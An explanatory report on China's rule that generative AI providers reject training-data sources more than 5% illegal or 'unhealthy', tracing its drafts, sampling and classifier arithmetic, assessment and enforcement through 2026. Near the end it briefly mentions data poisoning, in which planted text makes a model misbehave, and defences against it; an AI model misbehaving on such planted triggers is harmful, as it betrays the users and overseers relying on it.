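# China's 5% rule for generative AI training data

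## 2023: the first draft and its blacklist of sources

Chinese standards require companies that offer generative AI services to the public to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The standards committee TC260 proposed the rule in October 2023 and issued it in February 2024. Since 1 November 2025, the rule has been part of two national standards, one of which is the Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

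Training data are the text, images, audio and video that a model learns from, and developers use them in two rounds. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict each next word from the words before it, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It gets most of its command of language and factual knowledge from this round. In fine-tuning, which Chinese regulators call "optimization training", developers then train the model on a far smaller set of examples, many of them written or rated by people, until it answers questions the way the developers want. The rule applies to both rounds.

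Developers collect web text with programs that follow links from page to page, gathering more than any editor could read. This text includes encyclopedia articles and news, but also pornography, gambling advertisements, abusive comments, pirated books and private addresses. For Chinese developers, it also includes political writing that is illegal to publish in China. Bit Wise notes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that Chinese developers already struggle to find high-quality text free of pornography.

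TC260, known in 2023 as the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, writes China's technical standards for cybersecurity in consultation with companies and academics. Its members include officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the police, according to Reuters' *China proposes blacklist of sources used to train generative AI models*. The CAC, the country's internet regulator, coordinates the policing of online content nationwide, and companies must register public AI services with it.

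### The law behind the rule

This TC260 document gets its force from a regulation, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and is not itself a law. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Measures in July 2023, effective 15 August. The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a university or company that builds a model but doesn't offer it to the public.

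Article 4 lists what a service may not produce: incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination, including when they select training data, and to respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, avoid infringing intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data truer, more accurate, more objective and more diverse.

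Neither Article 4 nor Article 7 limits how much banned content the training data may contain. In the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, Article 4 lists political and obscene material as the object of the verb "generate", so the ban applies to output. Article 7 covers the sources and quality of data. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft of 11 October, extended the restrictions from what a model produces to what developers train it on, and set a numerical limit. Chinese industry analysts sum up the reasoning in a slogan that Bit Wise quotes as "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model that never trained on unwanted content will supposedly not produce it.

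The standard matters in practice because of Article 17 of the Measures. Any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a safety assessment and complete a filing under China's earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). To file, a provider gives the regulator documents about the service, including the safety assessment report, before launch. The first 11 providers completed the process on 31 August 2023, according to Conventus Law's legal commentary *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

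The Measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment, but TC260's draft did. Before applying, a provider would have to reach a conclusion on each of the draft's requirements ("conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable") and submit the results with supporting evidence. A company that ignored the 5% limit would therefore not break a statute just by doing so, but it would have to explain this in the report on which its launch depended. The draft allowed a provider to depart from a requirement if it explained why and proved that its own measures achieved the same safety effect.

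### What counts as illegal or unhealthy

The content that counts against a source is "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息), a category TC260 took from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), which have applied to websites, platforms and their users since March 2020. "Unhealthy" is also translated as "harmful", "adverse" or "undesirable". The Provisions list eleven illegal types and nine unhealthy ones, here in shortened form.

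| | Illegal information | Unhealthy information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opposing the basic principles of the constitution | Headlines that exaggerate and do not match the content |
| 2 | Endangering national security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power, damaging national unity | Gossip and scandal |
| 3 | Harming the honour or interests of the state | Improper comment on disasters and major accidents |
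| 4 | Distorting or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs | Sexual innuendo |
| 5 | Promoting terrorism or extremism | Gore, horror and cruelty |
| 6 | Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination | Inciting discrimination against groups or regions |
| 7 | Undermining religious policy, spreading cults or superstition | Vulgar or kitsch content |
| 8 | Spreading rumours that disturb economic or social order | Content that may lead minors into unsafe acts or bad habits |
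| 9 | Obscenity, gambling, violence, incitement to crime | Anything else that harms the online environment |
| 10 | Insult, slander, violation of privacy and other rights | |
| 11 | Anything else that laws or regulations prohibit | |

The list mixes aims that readers outside China will probably judge very differently from one another. Many countries have laws against terrorist propaganda, incitement to ethnic hatred and violations of privacy. But the ban on harming the honour of the state, or on denying the deeds of its official heroes, covers ordinary political criticism and historical argument.

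The Provisions also treat illegal and unhealthy information differently. They ban anyone from publishing illegal information, but require producers and platforms to "prevent and resist" unhealthy information, which platforms must also keep off home pages, trending lists and other prominent places. TC260's draft dropped that distinction and counted both kinds toward the same 5%. Under a literal reading, a celebrity gossip site with no political content could fail just as a dissident magazine could, and a misleading headline would count as much as a call to overthrow the government.

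How strictly a provider reads the list therefore matters a good deal, especially since each column ends in a catch-all. According to a commentary from Conventus Law, the boundaries are hard to draw, and some providers could become overly cautious and others too relaxed. Two companies could test the same website in good faith and get results on opposite sides of the 5% limit.

### The draft of 11 October 2023

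In only a few lines, the draft would require every provider to keep its own blacklist of sources. Providers would assess each source for safety, blacklist any with more than 5% illegal and unhealthy information, and not train on data from blacklisted sources. TC260 did not propose a central register of forbidden websites, although some of the headlines that followed could give that impression.

Under the draft, a provider that crawled a forum of 10,000 pages and counted by the page had to blacklist the whole forum if 501 pages contained illegal or unhealthy information. If only 500 did, the provider could keep the forum but could not train on those 500 pages, because a separate clause required it to filter all illegal and unhealthy information out of the corpus using keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. The 5% limit therefore applied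 to the share of such information in a source before filtering.

Counting by the page is an assumption, because TC260's draft did not specify a unit of counting or a sample size for the test. It also did not define a source, so a provider could have treated a large portal as one source or as fifty. The draft did not specify when the test should happen either; the February 2024 version split it into one check before collection and another after.

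Other clauses set no percentage. Providers could not train at all on information that the authorities had blocked under China's cybersecurity laws. A note cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets officials order network operators to remove prohibited information and have such information from abroad blocked. It is unclear whether the ban on blocked "information" covers every page of a blocked foreign news site or only the offending articles.

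The draft also called for several sources for each language and each type of data, with domestic and foreign sources "reasonably matched". The introduction to the English translation of TC260's draft interprets this as a demand for more foreign-language content. But the clause contains no ratio, and a developer whose corpus was mostly English could just as easily have read it as a reason to add Chinese text.

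The draft also had clauses on copyright and personal data. Providers would have to name a person responsible for intellectual property, who would check for infringements before training began, and they could not use a corpus with infringement problems. Using personal information would require consent or another lawful ground, and using biometric data such as faces would require written consent. The Conventus Law commentary found no clear legal basis for requiring that consent in writing. Providers would also have to keep licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data and records of what they had crawled, and they could not crawl websites that refused crawlers.

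The draft set a stricter limit than 5% for fine-tuning examples that people annotate to teach a model a skill. The provider would manually inspect samples from each batch, and any illegal or unhealthy content found in them would invalidate the entire batch.

### How the press and analysts read it

Reuters broke the news on the day of publication and led with the blacklist. Its longer report, which Benzinga's *China Proposes 'Blacklist' For AI Training Data* relayed, gave the 5% threshold. The report's examples of banned content were mostly political, such as undermining the socialist system, harming the country's image and jeopardizing national unity. VOI's *China Issues Security Requirements For Generative AI Services* added that analysts had considered July's Interim Measures much lighter than the CAC's first proposal in April, and that the new draft came just over a month after regulators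 had let Baidu and others open their chatbots to the public.

The South China Morning Post's *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models* described the draft as part of an attempt to balance the technology's benefits against its risks. The newspaper's summary gave the threshold as 5% "illegal content", omitting unhealthy content, the other half of the category. Its reporters had also asked Chinese chatbots whether Taiwan is part of China. Some refused to answer and ended the conversation, while others ended it after a brief yes. Services already on the market therefore had some kind of control on political answers before any 5% rule existed.

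MIT Technology Review's *China has a new plan for judging the safety of generative AI* (2023) gave the most detailed account a week later. In it, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the draft "a rubric or a playbook" for companies facing vague regulations. AIPressRoom's *China's plan to judge the safety of generative AI* reposted the passage. Sheehan thought Beijing was targeting both universal concerns, such as biased algorithms, and content that is sensitive only in China. He described the draft as an adaptation of an "already very sophisticated censorship infrastructure".

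TC260's draft calls for a sample of 4,000 items from the whole assembled corpus, at least 96% of which must be clean. The article confused this check with the separate source test, which it described as a random sample of 4,000 items from a single source, with blacklisting if more than 5% were not clean.

Later commentators have focused more on censorship. The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the 2023 standards as instructions for a "clean" dataset with all sensitive political content removed. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the series of standards to leaders' worries about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Bit Wise reaches a similar view from a 2024 version, whose mandatory keyword lists for spotting bad content cover only political and discrimination risks.

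The October draft already had that tilt. It prescribed at least 200 keywords for each risk under the heading of "socialist core values", 100 for each kind of discrimination, and none for copyright or privacy. This is fair evidence of priorities, but weaker than it looks, because the "socialist core values" heading also covers terrorism, violence and pornography. The China Media Project's summary describes the political filtering accurately but omits the other material that the same filter was meant to catch.

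Nobody seems to have explained why the figure is 5%. TC260's draft gives no reason, and news reports repeated the number without one. Some tolerance above zero is easy to justify, since hardly any large website is completely clean and both software and human reviewers make labelling mistakes, but the same argument would support 3% or 10% equally well. The draft doesn't explain its other round thresholds either. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, and 90% of its sampled answers had to be free of the listed risks. TC260 took comments until 25 October and kept the 5% figure in the final text, which it issued four months later.

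## 2024: how a source is tested and rejected

TC260's final text, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (TC260-003, 29 February 2024), kept the 5% limit but dropped the blacklist, so providers no longer had to list the sources they rejected. They now had to apply the limit twice, before collecting from a source and again afterwards. A website that failed could presumably pass a later test after cleaning up its comment section. The October 2023 draft had described no way off the blacklist.

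### From source to corpus

| Step | What the provider examines | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source test before collection | The source | None | Do not collect if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
| Source test after collection | What the provider collected from the source | None | Do not train on it if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtering | The whole corpus | Everything | Remove all illegal and unhealthy information |
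| Corpus check by hand | Random items from the whole corpus | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Corpus check by software | Random items from the whole corpus | 10% of the corpus | At least 98% clean |

The first test happens before the provider has the data, so it relies on a preview, such as some pages of a website or a vendor's sample. The second covers the data the provider actually collected, which can be quite different. Suppose 3% of a news site's content is illegal or unhealthy, but the crawler gathered mostly reader comments, 9% of which are. The provider then can't use any of the collected material, including the clean comments.

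TC260 did not specify whether a provider may filter the collected material before the second test. If filtering is allowed by then, almost any source would pass it, and only the first test would have much effect. The filtering clause comes after the clauses on both source tests, which suggests that providers may not filter earlier.

As in the draft, the 4,000 items in the corpus check are sampled from the entire corpus (全部语料). A corpus built from 1,000 sources would contribute an average of four items per source, far too few to expose one bad website among many. The press account of the draft mistakenly described sampling 4,000 items from every source, which for this corpus would mean reading four million.

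TC260 still set no sample size or method for the source test itself. A provider could check 50 pages or 50,000, using people or software.

The unit of counting also remained open, which can greatly change the result. If a source has 1,000 articles of 20 paragraphs each, and 100 of the articles contain one bad paragraph, then 10% of its articles are bad but only 0.5% of its paragraphs. The provider must reject the source if it counts articles, but the source passes if it counts paragraphs. A source was not defined until the 2025 standards.

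### What counts against a source

TC260 kept the draft's definition of illegal and unhealthy information as the 20 types in the 2019 Provisions. It added a note that the term refers "mainly" to information containing any of 29 of the 31 safety risks listed in the document's Appendix A.

| Category | Risks | What they cover | Counts toward the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion; endangering national security or harming the image of the state; separatism; terrorism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits | Yes |
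| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, breaches of business ethics, leaks of trade secrets, unfair competition, other | Yes |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | Yes |
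| Unsuitability for sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | No |

The corpus check uses all 31 risks, because TC260 defines the qualified rate as the share of sampled items containing none of them. A page of quack remedies might therefore not count against its source website, but could still count as a bad item in a medical chatbot's corpus.

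The note makes the rule somewhat easier to apply. Gossip and exaggerated headlines, both on the 2019 list, are not among the 29 risks, so the celebrity gossip site that a literal reading of the draft would have excluded now has a better chance of being accepted. It could still be rejected, because the word "mainly" leaves room to apply the 2019 list and each of the four categories that count toward the 5% ends in a catch-all.

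The 2019 Provisions do not mention intellectual property by name, but the 29 risks do, so pirated text now counts toward the 5%. Pirated text is hard to detect by reading, because an illegal copy of a novel contains the same words as a licensed one. A provider has to know where the text came from and who owns it. A separate clause, which sets no percentage limit, requires providers to identify the main infringement risks before training and not to use material in which they find infringement. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on copyright and on tracing data to its origin are difficult to enforce.

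TC260 dropped the draft's requirement for written consent to use biometric information, but it still required separate consent or another lawful ground to use sensitive personal information.

The political risks are the vaguest. The appendix does not exempt true statements from the risk of harming the image of the state, so a provider could count an accurate report on a corruption scandal against the newspaper that published it. The easiest way to comply would be to reject every source that discusses Chinese politics.

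However, providers also have to test their models on questions that the models should not refuse, covering subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A company that removed all politics from its data could have trouble meeting this limit. It needs political text that the authorities find acceptable, so the requirements together probably favour using official and mainstream sources over leaving politics out.

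### Keywords and classifiers

Providers find bad items with a keyword library, classification models and human reviewers. TC260 recommended a library of at least 10,000 keywords. It kept the draft's minimums for each "socialist core values" and discrimination risk, which add up to 2,500, so the provider can choose which risks the other 7,500 cover. TC260 also recommended updating the library at least once a week. This makes sense for political censorship because a new scandal can make a harmless name sensitive overnight.

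The 5% limit is a requirement, but the library size of 10,000 is only a recommendation. The Chinese text uses 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations, and failing to meet a recommendation does not affect the overall result of the assessment.

A keyword list matches only strings of characters, so it can't distinguish a gambling advertisement from a police warning about gambling, and it misses harmful text that avoids the listed words. Classifiers assess a whole passage or image, and TC260 requires them to cover all 31 risks. But it set no minimum accuracy for them, which matters more than exactly where the limit is set.

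### What the percentages imply

Suppose a provider tests a source by reading 100 random pages and rejects it if more than five are bad. A source with 8% bad pages will still pass about 18% of the time, and a source with only 3% will fail about 8% of the time. With 1,000 pages and the same 5% threshold, each error would occur in fewer than one test in a thousand. A source with exactly 5% bad pages has a roughly even chance of passing at any practical sample size.

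Two rounds of testing make the procedure stricter. If the provider reads 100 new pages in each round and the source is equally bad in both, the 8% source passes both rounds only about 3% of the time, while the 3% source fails at least one about 16% of the time. But TC260 did not forbid repeating a failed test. A provider that made up to five attempts at one round would get the 8% source through that round about 63% of the time.

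A provider with thousands of sources will probably use software for much of the counting, and the software's mistakes will affect the result. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of bad items and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. In a source of 10,000 items, of which 100 (1%) are bad, it would flag 90 bad items and 495 clean ones, so about 85% of the flagged items would be clean. The reported share would be about 5.9%, and the provider would reject a source that is well within the 5% limit.

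The provider could correct for this if it knew both error rates. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from the reported 5.85% and dividing by 0.85 (the 90% detection rate minus the 5% false-alarm rate) gives the true 1%. TC260 did not ask for this correction. A poor classifier can also err in the provider's favour. If it catches half of the bad items and flags 0.5% of the clean ones, it reports about 4.5% for a source that is 8% bad.

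Safety classifiers can disagree enough to change whether a source passes the 5% rule. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four of them over the same 7.94 million AI-generated training images. Three rated 1.21%, 1.72% and 2.43% of the images unsafe, and the fourth rated 12.76% unsafe. If the collection were a single source under the rule, the choice of classifier would decide whether a provider could use it. These classifiers look for general harms such as violence and sexual content, so the spread could be larger or smaller for Chinese political content.

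A corpus can fail the corpus check even if all its sources pass the source tests. If exactly 5% of each source is bad, 500 of every 10,000 unfiltered items are bad. The provider must remove about 21% of those bad items (105) to make the corpus 96% clean, or about 61% (307) to make it 98% clean. Both figures assume that the filter removes no clean items.

The classifier from the earlier example could do this. It would leave 50 bad items among 9,075, or about 0.6%, though it would also discard 475 clean ones. It could even bring a source that was 15% bad down to about 1.8%. So why does the rule reject whole sources at 5% if filtering can clean much worse ones?

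TC260 gave no answer. The best argument for the source test is probably that nobody knows how much a filter misses, and a website full of obvious violations is likely to contain subtler ones too. The drawback is that the test also rejects everything clean on the site. This matters little for a pornography site, but a forum where 6% of posts are bad may have plenty of useful writing in the other 94%.

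The software half of the corpus check allows at most 2% of items to be flagged, so a clean corpus would fail if the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of its items. But if a provider has already filtered its corpus with the same classifier, the check will find almost nothing, because the provider has deleted the items the classifier flags. TC260 did not require providers to use different software for filtering and checking.

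The human review of 4,000 items is therefore the more informative check. A corpus passes if at most 160 of those items are bad. If 5% of the whole corpus were bad, it would pass only about 0.2% of the time, assuming the sample is random and the readers judge correctly.

### Who tests, and who answers for the result

The provider runs all these tests itself or hires an outside assessor of its choice, then includes the results in the safety assessment report it submits with its filing. According to industry insiders cited by Bit Wise, essentially no provider had hired an outside assessor by 2024.

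The company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment, and the person responsible for its legal part must all sign an in-house report. TC260 restricted the second role to a main manager or the head of cybersecurity, and the third to a main manager or the head of legal affairs. A legal representative who also heads one of those departments may sign in both capacities, with a note. The signatures make it hard for senior managers to claim later that they knew nothing about the data.

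A report does not automatically fail because the provider missed a requirement. TC260 kept the draft's exception for other measures with the same safety effect, and added that a provider whose measures still fall short should describe what it has done and how it plans to comply later. The overall conclusion is then that the service "partially" meets the requirements. That label applies whether the company missed one clause or nearly all of them, and TC260 did not specify how regulators should treat either case.

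A company that builds on somebody else's model usually can't test the data that went into it, so TC260 required providers using a third party's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) to choose one already filed with the regulator. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* warned that strict enforcement would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Meta's Llama 2. According to Bit Wise, some Chinese lawyers thought that enough fine-tuning would still make a foreign model acceptable. The draft national standard of May 2024 omitted the clause.

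TC260-003 was not legally binding and ranked below a national standard. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, says TC260 chose to issue a "technical document" because companies urgently needed something to comply with and this form let it skip the open call for drafters. The drafters nevertheless included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Zhipu AI and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. No European company was among the main drafters, and a few foreign companies objected to parts of the text in closed-door sessions.

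In practice the document had more force than its rank suggests. Geopolitechs describes it as one of the provisional rules that Chinese companies widely follow because regulators back them, and notes that it was the only detailed guide to the safety assessment required by the Interim Measures. According to the Guangzhou city government's filing guide, after a company submits its assessment report, the provincial internet regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the provincial regulator is satisfied, the national regulator reviews both again.

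Provincial regulators often ask for better scores than the written rules require, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services and is cited by Bit Wise. NetEase's examples are test questions and refusal rates, which an official with access to the model can check directly. The share of bad pages in a source is much harder to verify from outside. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, also cited by Bit Wise, argued that companies may train on non-compliant data and hide it.

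## 2025 and 2026: national standards, inspection and company practice

In April 2025, China's market regulator and its standardization agency issued the two national standards that contain the 5% limit. GB/T 45654-2025 builds on TC260-003 and covers the whole service, from training data to user complaints. GB/T 45652-2025 covers only the data for pre-training and fine-tuning. The "T" means a standard is recommended, but the introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 links it to filing and official testing, the processes that had already given TC260-003 practical force.

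As with TC260-003, companies that have to apply the source test helped write GB/T 45654-2025. Its drafters include iFlytek, MiniMax and DeepSeek.

The data standard changed a good deal after its April 2024 draft, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). The draft had no 5% limit and only required providers to use several sources, record any risky content they found and pass the corpus check.

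| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 | GB/T 45652, April 2024 draft | GB/T 45652-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit | Before and after collection | Before and after collection | None | At collection and at pre-processing |
| Sampling in the source test | Not specified | Random, no minimum size | No source test | Required at pre-processing, no minimum size |
| Definition of a source | None | Domain, data provider, open dataset "or the like" | None | None |
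| Sources per type of data | Several | Several | Several | At least two, each supplying at least 1% |
| Ban on information the authorities have blocked | Yes | No | No | No |

### What the new wording changes

Under TC260-003, a provider could have judged a website by its front page. Random sampling rules that out, but TC260 still set no minimum sample size, so a bad website can pass if the sample is small. GB/T 45654-2025 also explicitly accepts keyword or classifier checks instead of manual ones.

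The May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), already no longer contained the ban on blocked information. A football report from a blocked foreign news site, for example, now goes through the same 5% test and filter as any other text. The practical effect may be small, since much of what officials block would presumably count as illegal information anyway.

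The 2025 standards clarified the rule on matching domestic and foreign data. A provider that uses foreign data must combine it with a reasonable share of domestic data in the same training batch, while a corpus with no foreign data passes. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English version of the final standard.

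GB/T 45654-2025 no longer cites the 2019 Provisions to define illegal and unhealthy information. It keeps only the note about the 29 risks, and the appendix that lists them is for reference. A provider could therefore argue for a somewhat different list, but the standard gives assessors no other, so most providers will probably use this one.

The assessment methods in Appendix B, including the corpus check, the keyword minimums and the refusal tests, are also for reference. The main text of GB/T 45654-2025 contains only two percentages, the 5% limit on sources and a requirement that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be clean. A provider that also follows GB/T 45652-2025 will still face the corpus check, because that standard includes it in the main text.

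GB/T 45652-2025 explicitly applies both source tests to fine-tuning data and is stricter about the result, requiring that the data contain no known risky content after filtering. For text generated by other AI services, a developer must record the service's provider, its version and the date. A company that trains its model on another chatbot's answers, a technique known as distillation, would presumably have to treat that chatbot as a source and test its answers against the 5% limit.

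### Domain, vendor or dataset

The definition of a source in GB/T 45654-2025 gives providers a choice, and the choice can decide whether they may use a website.

Suppose a provider has 100 domains of 1,000 pages each. In three of them, 60% of the pages are bad, and in the other 97, 0.5% are. If the provider tests each domain separately, it must reject those three. If the same pages come as a single open dataset, 2,285 of the 100,000 pages are bad, or about 2.3%, and the whole dataset passes. It would stay under 5% even if seven of the domains were 60% bad.

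The provider must still filter whatever passes. A filter that catches 90% of bad pages would leave about 230 in the single dataset, compared with about 50 if the provider had first rejected the three domains. The provider would therefore keep about 180 more bad pages, but also up to 1,200 clean ones that the domain test would have rejected.

The definition can also work against a provider. If a forum has a million posts and 6% are bad, it fails when tested as a single domain, and the provider loses 940,000 clean posts. But if the forum has ten boards of equal size, with 42% bad posts on one and 2% on each of the others, testing each board separately would let the provider keep nine of them. The words "or the like" might allow this, but TC260 doesn't say whether a section of a website can be a source.

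The provider could also buy the forum's posts from a data vendor, since a vendor counts as a source too. If the posts made up a quarter of the vendor's package and only 1% of the rest was bad, 2.25% of the whole package would be bad, and it would pass. The vendor would have to supply a contract and evidence of the data's origin and safety, and the provider would have to review these but would not have to test the forum's posts separately.

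TC260's standard GB/T 45654-2025 closed a loophole for open datasets that consist largely of links. It treats the pages or images a provider downloads from those links as data the provider collected itself, so the provider can't rely on the dataset's licence and must keep its own collection records.

The 1% minimum in GB/T 45652-2025 encourages developers to group websites into larger sources. If every source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, no type can have more than 100 sources, and all text in one language counts as one type. A developer that crawled 50,000 Chinese websites and treated each as a source would get an average of 0.002% of its Chinese text from each. It would have to drop nearly all of them or group them, and grouping can let bad websites pass the 5% test. Without grouping, small specialist sites would be the most likely to be dropped, however clean they are.

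TC260 may have meant the 1% to apply only to open-source datasets, which might resolve this conflict. The evaluation part of GB/T 45652-2025 mentions the figure under the heading of open-source datasets, but the requirement itself is not limited to them.

### What assessors look at

Under Appendix B of GB/T 45654-2025, an assessor samples at least 10% of the provider's records of source tests done before collection and at least 10% of those done after. For each record, the assessor checks the share of illegal and unhealthy information and, if that share exceeded 5%, what the provider did. If the provider used even one source above the limit, the result is "does not conform".

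The sample is small, though. If a provider has 100 sources and wrongly kept three, an assessor who draws ten records will miss all three about 73% of the time. False records are even harder to catch. If a provider recorded 4% for a website where the true share is 15%, the assessor would pass it, because the method doesn't require retesting the website.

GB/T 45652-2025 would make such a retest fairly easy. Providers must attach a web address to every item they took from a website, and assessors check these labels on at least 1,000 items, up from 100 in the draft. Inspectors could use the addresses to sort the data by domain and calculate each domain's share, even if the provider had tested all the domains together, though TC260 doesn't ask them to do this.

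Assessors treat personal information much more strictly. They sample at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item with personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information with neither, a sample of 4,000 would include at least one such item about 98% of the time. A website can therefore pass the source test easily and still contain a page that causes the data to fail the privacy check.

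GB/T 45654-2025 also omits TC260-003's requirement that three managers sign an in-house report, and its exception for other measures with the same safety effect. Regulators may still ask for signatures as part of the filing.

### How companies screen their data

Much of the public information about screening by individual companies comes from the regulator. According to a CAC statement in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), DeepSeek has built anomaly detection into the collection and pre-processing of its data to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models. This defends against data poisoning, in which somebody plants text to make a model misbehave, but it doesn't measure the share of illegal content in a source. The CAC also credits Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, with a review system for conversations in which the user's intention changes partway through.

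In a second statement, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), the CAC says the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie are subject to strict review of their raw training data. Neither statement gives the number of sources a company rejected, the size of its samples or the error rate of its classifiers. Neither mentions Moonshot, the developer of Kimi.

Companies also have commercial reasons to screen. In 2023, an article generated by iFlytek's chatbot Spark was found to insult Mao Zedong, and the company lost $1.6 billion in market value, according to the China Media Project. The loss probably frightened developers more than a recommended standard could.

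Developers can reduce the risk by using text that an official body has already vetted. The China Media Project reported in 2024 that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had created several such datasets, including a "mainstream values corpus" ("mainstream" as the party defines it). Other datasets consist of People's Daily articles or material on Xi Jinping Thought. Under the 2025 standards, a developer would still have to test a vetted corpus, but it should pass easily.

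But vetted text can't replace the open web. A model trained only on party newspapers would presumably be poor at casual conversation, programming and much else. Usable Chinese text is also scarce. People's Data, a subsidiary of the newspaper, reported in 2024 that only 1.3% of some five billion items available for training large models were in Chinese. The company stands to gain from this claim because its parent supplies Chinese datasets, but Chinese researchers complain of the same shortage.

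Local governments are trying to increase the supply. Shanghai subsidizes companies' purchases of high-quality training data with "corpus vouchers", under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Governments also hold plenty of data, but Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, found four obstacles to building and opening public corpora: officials don't understand, don't want to, aren't able to, and don't dare to because they worry about security and compliance.

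### Filings and enforcement

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that directly use a filed model had completed a simpler local registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so providers completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

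Regulators should therefore have many safety assessment reports with results on the 5% limit, but none appears to be public. The CAC's announcement also doesn't give the number of failed applications, so the growth in filings could mean that companies comply well or that regulators rarely object.

Enforcement campaigns have mostly targeted what AI systems produce. The CAC began a three-month campaign in April 2025, and its first phase was supposed to strengthen "source governance", according to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* lists the results as over 960,000 pieces of illegal content removed, nearly 3,700 accounts closed and action taken on more than 3,500 AI products. These figures don't show whether anyone checked a training corpus.

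The 2026 campaign was more closely related to training data. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that it would also examine large models' registration and safety reviews. In the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. Regulators in Zhejiang province, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, had companies correct problems in several areas, including the safety of training data.

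The authorities also took down nine open-source datasets, the nearest thing to public enforcement of the source rule. The CAC called the datasets non-compliant but didn't name them or explain why. The campaign also targeted data poisoning, so the removals may have had nothing to do with the 5% limit.

In September, the CAC published seven groups of example cases from the second phase. They included vulgar AI remakes of classic novels, fake footage of disasters, impersonation of public figures and chatbots with pornographic content. None concerned a source of training data. Chinese regulators don't seem to have announced any penalty for exceeding the 5% limit, though they could be enforcing it privately by sending filings back for correction. The lack of announced penalties also fits the fact that officials can check a model's answers far more easily than its sources.

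### The fear of falling behind

*China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, described the November 2025 rules as formalizing requirements that Beijing had been working out with AI companies. Chatbots must train on data filtered for politically sensitive content and pass an ideological test before launch. But people familiar with the government's thinking told the newspaper that the authorities don't want to regulate too much, because that could leave China with "second-tier status" behind the United States. Those sources are anonymous, and the report mentions no proposal to relax the 5% limit.

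According to the Journal text in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, Chinese models were scoring well in international rankings at the time, but keeping up could become harder as AI systems grew more sophisticated. The newspaper also cited researchers outside China who found that Chinese chatbots were often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography. Developers can therefore build strong models under these rules, but the rankings don't measure how much better the models would have been without them.

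Some Chinese researchers want looser rules on data. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, argues for a policy of "lenient entry, strict exit" (宽进严出), under which the state would relax its control of the data that go into a model and concentrate on what comes out and how people use it. Lin concedes that regulating at the start is cheaper for the state, but warns that it may hold back technology and the market. The main complaints are that getting permission for every copyrighted work would cost too much and that small companies can't afford to check by hand whether software has removed all personal details.

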